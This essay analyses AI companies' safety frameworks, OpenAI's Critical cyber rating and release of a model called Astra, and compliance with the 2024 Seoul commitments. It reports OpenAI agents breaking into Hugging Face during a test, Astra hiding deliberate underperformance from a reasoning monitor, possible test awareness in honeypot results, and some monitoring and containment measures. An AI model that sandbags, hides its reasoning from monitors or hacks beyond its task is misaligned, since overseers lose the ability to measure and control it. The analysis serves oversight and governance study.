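The 2021 baseline helps prevent drift in the same way as the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's weapons threshold. OpenAI also uses it in the High threshold for biological weapons, which compares a novice's prospects with what was possible using the tools available in 2021.

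### What rivals and older models change

Section 4.3 of version 2, a marginal-risk clause, applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" the release, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that proves they are.

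*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the clause but doubted that OpenAI would keep the third condition. A company with an official way to admit that its safeguards have become weaker is more likely to admit it. But the clause only requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than those of one careless competitor, so the more careless that competitor is, the weaker OpenAI's may become. The first condition doesn't fix this, because OpenAI would be measuring its own contribution against a risk that the competitor had just raised.

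OpenAI never invokes the clause in its statements about Astra, the model it rated Critical. But competitors also matter under section 4.2, which lists the baseline risk from other companies' models among the factors OpenAI's advisers should weigh when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. The section doesn't require OpenAI to say publicly how much that factor counted.

Under footnote 6, if OpenAI has found that a model is below High, versions made by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning it or compressing it ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This avoids pointless testing, but it also creates a moving baseline, because each new version is compared only with its parent. The main text does cover derived models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability",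 but someone has to test a model, or at least examine it closely, to discover an unexpected increase.

By September 2026 OpenAI was treating its main models as High for both biology and cybersecurity, so the footnote could exempt little in those two categories. It could still matter for self-improvement, where OpenAI had not rated any of its GPT-6 models High.

### The instruction to halt

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended, real-world critical systems. (A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

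OpenAI wrote beside this threshold that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any, and the examples in the appendix are all for High. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. This left the risk that a model would reach the threshold before the safeguards were defined, which Anthropic had also taken when it left ASL-4 mostly undefined.

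The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and may decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### From doubt to release in 27 days

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra, and it announced this the next day. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the model's weights. It also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including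 in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

Another cause of the slowdown was a cyber test in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold. The new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models were using.

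*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, rated Astra Critical and reported that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, because in one task it failed with the assigned flaw and recalled a different one that worked. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it had found during the test.

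OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it broke out of a hardened browser's protections, though the experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

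Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

### The rule and the response

| What version 2 called for at Critical | What OpenAI did with Astra |
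|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused the work that did not meet new controls and let the rest continue |
| Update the framework before a model gets there (an expectation) | Said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and rated Astra two weeks later against the thresholds of 2025 |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Isolation, encryption, monitoring of all Astra's tool use, and an alignment test that Astra models had to pass before wider internal use |
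| Sufficient safeguards before release | Stronger refusals, monitors for misuse and for unauthorised actions, and advanced cyber functions only for approved users |
| A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by leadership | Both, on the basis of an internal report on the safeguards |
| Published test results, reasoning and a description of safeguards | A long system card on the day of release, with a summary of the internal report |

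OpenAI followed most of these provisions. Its compliance with the first is harder to assess, because it did not halt all development of Astra in August. OpenAI could argue that this provision applies only once a model is Critical, and that until 1 September it had only failed to rule out that Astra was. For models that OpenAI merely expects to reach Critical, version 2 calls for additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI added.

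By the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it had also written something resembling a Critical standard. Its 1 September announcement sets out the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new exploits for hardened critical systems, and to rapidly detect and contain dangerous unauthorised actions by the model. It attached no test score or level of confidence to these goals. In the same announcement, it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. If a halt ends once the company has described sufficient safeguards, the company has little reason to describe demanding ones.

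OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions but released the rest of the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced tools at first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a demonstration exploit with its ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent with the settings for approved defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a release that began with a limited set of organisations and expanded to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

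OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first announced its doubts. It says it delayed parts of the development and release, but it has not given the original release date, so the delay caused by the threshold may be shorter than 27 days. The two-week training pause was due to the Hugging Face attack, not the threshold.

### Did the threshold hold?

OpenAI's definition of Critical did not drift as a test of capability. OpenAI wrote the definition almost sixteen months before having to apply it, and quoted both conditions unchanged in August and September 2026. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research three times that year, and one of those rewrites came a week before the date of an assessment.

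OpenAI also interpreted its definition of Critical against its own interest. The first condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and exploits "of all severity levels". The expert trials that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system, and Irregular had found no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have found a reason to wait in these gaps, much as Anthropic found one when it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. Instead, OpenAI acted while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, and then declared that it had. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* is hostile to much of the system card but agrees with the rating.

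The declaration also had disadvantages. Research stopped or slowed for weeks, and OpenAI released a flagship product with some of its most valuable functions locked, all without Astra first causing a disaster.

The argument that the threshold drifted is that OpenAI released the model two days after the rating, on its own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. Four private companies had looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, and government testers had examined the model, but none of them could veto the release. The advisory group's recommendation is not public. The staff doing the work may also have changed just beforehand. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

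The safeguard against the model's own misbehaviour had also become weaker in one respect. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts and fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this in secret.

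That result shows only an ability to deceive, since OpenAI had ordered the deception. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better in some other trials, and caught every attack on a planted target. But under version 2, the safeguards should hold up against any ability to undermine them that OpenAI discovers. The result also matters for the thresholds, because a model that can hide its ability can stay below any threshold that depends on test scores.

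OpenAI's main evidence that Astra was better behaved came from the same planted targets, or honeypots, which gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* called this alarming, because a model clever enough to recognise a trap would also score zero. The worry has some support. In a simulation of agents' coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83 per cent of cases, against 2.56 per cent for Sol. Better behaviour and better detection of traps would both produce a fall from 56 per cent to zero, so the result cannot distinguish between them. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish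 that the model is reliable in other settings, and it logged the change openly.

The system card also draws nearly all its comparisons with a single model, Sol, whose behaviour had looked worst, so "better than Sol" is an undemanding standard. OpenAI retired several older cyber tests because models had come close to the maximum score, and it warned readers against comparing most scores with those in earlier cards. It had good reasons, and it ran Sol on the new tests, but anyone who wanted to follow cyber capability across five or six models would have to combine results from different tests.

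OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. According to the system card, Astra does not reach this level. The evidence comes from five sets of tasks, including one on finding bugs in old experiments, where Astra solved 32 of 41. None of the five measures how much faster OpenAI's researchers now work, which is what the threshold is meant to capture.

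Finally, the pause did little to slow the models after Astra. In September OpenAI disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, the day it restarted its large run, and that this model was already performing at an unprecedented level. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* infers from OpenAI's dates that the new model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics eight days into its training, and argues that pauses of a few weeks will not mean much if a developer can produce a stronger model that quickly.

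The definition of the danger did not drift because it was specific enough for others to catch OpenAI ignoring it, but the required response was not defined as specifically. OpenAI has since become more precise. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on 18 November OpenAI set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online, and OpenAI must be able to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider with access could check the 35-second limit, whereas nobody could check "sufficiently minimize".

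### Limits measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. Under the plan, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and would revise the limits as they went. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

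Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Better language models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. If the probability were always one in four, its perplexity would be 4.

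This could help prevent drift because developers could run the same passage through every model for years and get one comparable series of results, without having to argue about what counts as "many" hardened systems. A limit that the industry sets jointly would also be harder for one company to change when it needs a looser one.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, so it can make the model a much better hacker or researcher without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could therefore keep adding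 the abilities the limit was meant to restrain without changing its model's perplexity. The developer could also choose a passage on which its model did badly, unless the companies had fixed the text and how to divide it into tokens beforehand.

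## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul in 2024, and who kept them

On 21 May 2024, well before Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

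### The eight clauses

The archive copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered clauses.

| Clause | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come |
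| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources, and keep its internal governance under review |
| VII | To be publicly transparent about how it carries out the commitments, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets, and to share more with trusted bodies such as its home government |
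| VIII | To explain how outsiders, "if at all", help assess its risks, its framework and whether it follows the framework |

Clause IV, the strictest, allows a company to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below its thresholds. The company must stop if no safeguard can achieve that. The clause makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the commitments, but within a year they wrote such exceptions into their own frameworks. Google also added a warning to its framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

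Clause II should help against habituation because companies have to track how close a model is to a threshold, so they should notice a near miss before any harm occurs. The signatories also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". A company may change its approach if it publicly explains the change and its reasons, so loosening a threshold without explanation would break the commitments. But they name no body to collect the companies' frameworks, check them or rule on a breach, and they contain no penalty.

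### Who published

Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. Several others waited until the last days before the deadline, which was the Paris summit. Meta published its framework in the week before the summit. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025.

Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) later signed the commitments, bringing the total to twenty. According to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government added them to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

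METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. The table combines that count with the list of missing frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status in December 2025 | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
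| Published something that METR did not count | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document dealt with severe risks from frontier models.

All three Chinese signatories are in the bottom row, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. However, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes a separate set of voluntary commitments by seventeen Chinese developers, which includes a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not published a framework either, so the gap was not limited to Chinese developers.

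The deadline seems to have influenced companies that already meant to comply but to have had little effect on the rest. When it passed, an outside tracker gave failing grades to six of the sixteen original signatories. Ten months later, METR's lists still showed six of the sixteen without a qualifying framework.

### How outsiders graded the results

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, produced the tracker and published its results on 19 February 2025. It gave each company a letter grade for its policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency,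 reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that six companies had complied fully, four partly and six not at all. These figures come from the same tracker, so they don't confirm it independently.

METR recorded whether each policy contained certain elements, and did not grade their quality. This makes it possible to check the twelve frameworks against the most important clauses:

- Nine had capability thresholds. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none.
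- Nine had conditions for halting deployment.
- Eight had conditions for halting development.

At the end of 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had a published policy with the basic parts of clauses II and IV: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The two methods give different results for Meta. Its framework is among the six most complete by METR's method, but The Midas Project listed Meta among the companies that fell short. A framework can contain every element and still commit the company to little. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That sentence earns Meta credit in a count of elements, but may earn none from a reader who asks what Meta would have to do even at a loss. The letter grades depend more on the grader's opinion, but they come closer to measuring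 how much a framework binds the company, which is what matters for drift.

The nonprofit SaferAI took a third approach in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. SaferAI wrote that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

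### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 led to the most public argument about whether a signatory had broken its commitments. TIME reported that Google published a short model card 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, Google added a longer document that described specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google had called the release "experimental" and said it had already run its safety tests, but it made the model available to all its free users within days.

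On 29 August sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had examined the model. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

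The parliamentarians had a good case that Google ignored the purpose of the commitments, but a weaker case that it broke the commitments' terms. The signatories promised to report publicly on their models but did not say when. Clause I requires a risk assessment before deployment, which Google said it had carried out, and calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Clause VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part. Google's April document explained this badly, though a lenient reader could accept it.

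The British government, which had helped to launch the commitments, was asked in Parliament in July 2025 what assessment it had made of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and was in discussions with the developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She welcomed Google's latest framework but gave no assessment. The AI Security Institute was part of Clark's department, so the government could tell when it had received the model.

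Like Google, OpenAI and xAI published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and its safety report 22 days later. It then published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text partly supports this argument, since it defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no report by the end of August. These four cases at three companies are too few to establish a trend, but each made it easier for the next company to treat a missing report as ordinary.

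### Paris and New Delhi

At Seoul, twenty-seven countries and the EU also planned to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). These would have given the companies an outside standard to measure their own thresholds against.

The leaders' declaration from the Paris summit noted the earlier voluntary commitments but did not report who had kept them, even though the companies' deadline had just passed. Britain did not sign the declaration. The minister Twycross (2025) explained in a letter to a fellow peer that the government agreed with much of it but wanted more practical clarity on global governance.

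The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the subject. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, traces how the summit series began with existential risks from frontier AI and came to centre on AI's real-world effects. More than ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration of voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

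Companies also signed two new promises in New Delhi. The first was to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* says the aim was to provide evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". The second concerned how well AI works in different languages. These may be useful, but neither sets a threshold for severe risk or requires anyone to check the thresholds promised at Seoul.

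### Did the commitments work?

The best evidence for the Seoul commitments is the growth in the number of frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by December 2025 there were twelve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have had frameworks without the commitments, but Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft probably would not all have published within a few days of one another without a deadline.

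The frameworks also gave lawmakers something to build on. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers. In January 2025, the British government told Parliament that it would introduce binding rules building on the Seoul commitments (UK Parliament, 2025). The idea of a framework predates Seoul, so the commitments don't deserve all the credit for the laws, but a law is easier to pass when most large companies have already promised to do what it requires.

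One argument against the commitments is that missing the deadline had no formal consequence. Developers had also been slow to act on an earlier agreement. At Bletchley in 2023, four of them agreed to let the British government test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three had not yet done so by late April 2024, before the Seoul summit. The companies that did publish frameworks after Seoul mostly left themselves discretion. More than two years after signing, five of the largest had fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described these as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides. It also noted that the companies had expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, which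 suggests that the prospect of legal obligations prompted changes that the Seoul promise alone could not.

Both cases are largely right. The commitments got more companies to write thresholds down, but did very little to hold those thresholds in place afterwards. The clearest example is Anthropic, which had signed clause IV and then, in February 2026, removed from its own policy the general promise to stop described in that clause. It explained its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires of a company that changes its approach. The signatories never gave anyone the job of deciding whether a company may drop clause IV altogether as long as it explains why.

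### Thresholds without a custodian

A commitment that nobody oversees can still help somewhat against habituation. The eight clauses have not changed since May 2024, so outsiders can use them to measure how far a company has moved, as the sixty parliamentarians did. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group was also worried about other apparent violations, but chose Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. Which company faces this kind of enforcement therefore depends partly on where campaign groups are based.

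The people who might object can also get used to lapses. Mulloy had to sign a waiver each time the shuttle flew despite his launch constraint, which left a record for the Presidential Commission to find. A company that missed the Paris deadline didn't have to sign anything, and no official had to decide that the lapse was acceptable, so nobody had to give a reason that others could later examine.

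The British government was the most natural custodian of the commitments, but it gradually lost interest in the role. It did not introduce the binding rules it had promised in January 2025. When the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in April 2026 about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, he answered that Britain preferred to regulate nearly all AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The matter reopened only after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

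Without any power to punish, a custodian could have kept a dated list of frameworks and changes, asked every signatory once a year how close its models had come to its thresholds, and published the answers and refusals. METR does part of the first task on its own initiative. The annual questions would have given outsiders a year-by-year record of how signatories applied clause II.

Companies have instead kept signing new pledges. Six companies, all original Seoul signatories except Nvidia, joined a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In early December, several of them endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). A new pledge can improve on an old one,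 and the White House accord includes independent audits, but companies can also sign a new pledge without addressing whether they kept the last one.

In September 2026, three state legislators who had written AI safety laws proposed a different agreement, in which the leading companies would pace development until safety research catches up, with independent verification that they are doing so (Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

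## How often frameworks were loosened, and whether developers said so

Zhu measured how much readers can learn about a revised framework from the kind of public explanation that the Seoul commitments call for. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve published frameworks and whatever each developer wrote about its revisions. Seven frameworks had more than one version by September 2026, giving nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu compared the versions in twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment.

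### Counting silent changes

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether with a "must" or only a "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version, then for new commitments without a predecessor, and recorded 710 entries. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer discloses, or what happens as a consequence. Going from "will" to "may" counts, but rewording a sentence at the same strength doesn't. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

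Each change was then classified by what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision alone. A change is announced if the account shows that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what happened to it. For example, Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but since February 2026 it has had to do so only every twelve. It described this as "adjusting the update cadence" to fit regulation, so readers could tell that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled. A change is silent if the account gives no hint of it.

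The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes when it replaced the beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The share of changes that went unannounced is 0.24 by the lenient measure, which counts only the 10 it did not mention, and 0.57 by the strict measure, which also counts the 14 it partly announced. OpenAI announced its marginal-risk clause. It did not mention the footnote that exempts distilled and fine-tuned models, or that it had dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing.

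### Most changes loosened something

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
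| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across these eight revisions, Zhu found that 64 per cent of material changes counted as silent on the strict reading and 30 per cent on the lenient one. Only the strict reading counts a change as silent when the developer mentioned the subject but didn't say what it had changed, which was the case for about a third of all changes. These rates exclude the other four traced revisions, all by xAI, because xAI published no account of them. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the totals to about 71 and 43 per cent.

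Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them Meta's. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the weakened share would fall to 48 per cent. That count is too generous, because a new commitment may say only that the developer "may" do something, and a new commitment about one danger does not keep an existing threshold for another from drifting. But developers were adding to their frameworks while loosening older commitments.

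Developers were also less open about loosening than about tightening. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings were silent, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Developers therefore mentioned weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but were less likely to say in which direction the commitment had changed.

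Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy would explain why a changelog has gaps, since the people writing it know only the changes they had in mind, but not why the gaps would favour the company. Zhu thinks the pattern fits another sociological concept, decoupling, in which an organisation's formal structure differs from what it does. But leaving a change out is not evidence of an intent to hide it, and the people who write changelogs may be more interested in the parts they added.

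Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but fully identified only 28 of 86 material changes. Its omissions included the removal of a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Rates were lower where developers listed more separate items, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

### Google DeepMind's missing figure

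*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study that gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18 per cent, ranked Anthropic first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, got 24 per cent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. Like METR's count of elements, the scores do not measure whether a practice is well designed. They also go out of date, and Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, the version that earned its 34 per cent.

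Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during the scoring. Stelling and colleagues found that each had made some commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. They acknowledged that a company might be correcting a bad threshold, or changing only what it published.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) set a threshold, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level, for models that "can or has been" used to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Seven months later, version 3.0 covered only models that had already been used this way. It also dropped the 2x example and compared progress with "historical rates" instead of 2020-2024 rates. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

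Version 2.0 also left Google DeepMind some room, because the doubling was only an example. But its dates fixed a baseline, which together with a rough figure gave outsiders something to measure. METR could dispute Anthropic's position in 2026 because Anthropic had committed to a factor of two, and nobody can do the same calculation for "substantially". The wording also lacks "can", so the threshold is met only after the acceleration has happened.

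Version 3.0 softened other commitments as well. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low) through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, it "may" update them if it thinks this necessary. Version 2.0 already let the company adjust its protection against theft for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended this comparison to decisions about releasing a model. Stelling and colleagues objected to the new marginal-risk clause and wrote, incorrectly, that version 2.0 had nothing like it.

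Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind also considers the record of past misuse when deciding how strong safeguards must be. Attempted attacks are evidence about the hazard and can justify stronger safeguards. But the framework also lets a record of little misuse justify weaker ones, which is close to how NASA reasoned about the O-rings. By Zhu's count, the company weakened 17 commitments in version 3.0 and fully announced none of those changes.

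### The exception

By contrast, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, strengthened 10 existing commitments and weakened 6. It had the lowest strict rate of the eight revisions. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds meant to catch "significant" harm before it becomes "severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models stealthy enough that they might undermine human control. The company also raised its standard of protection against theft to cover insiders. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member called the update a meaningful improvement but complained that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or how significant harm differs from severe harm.

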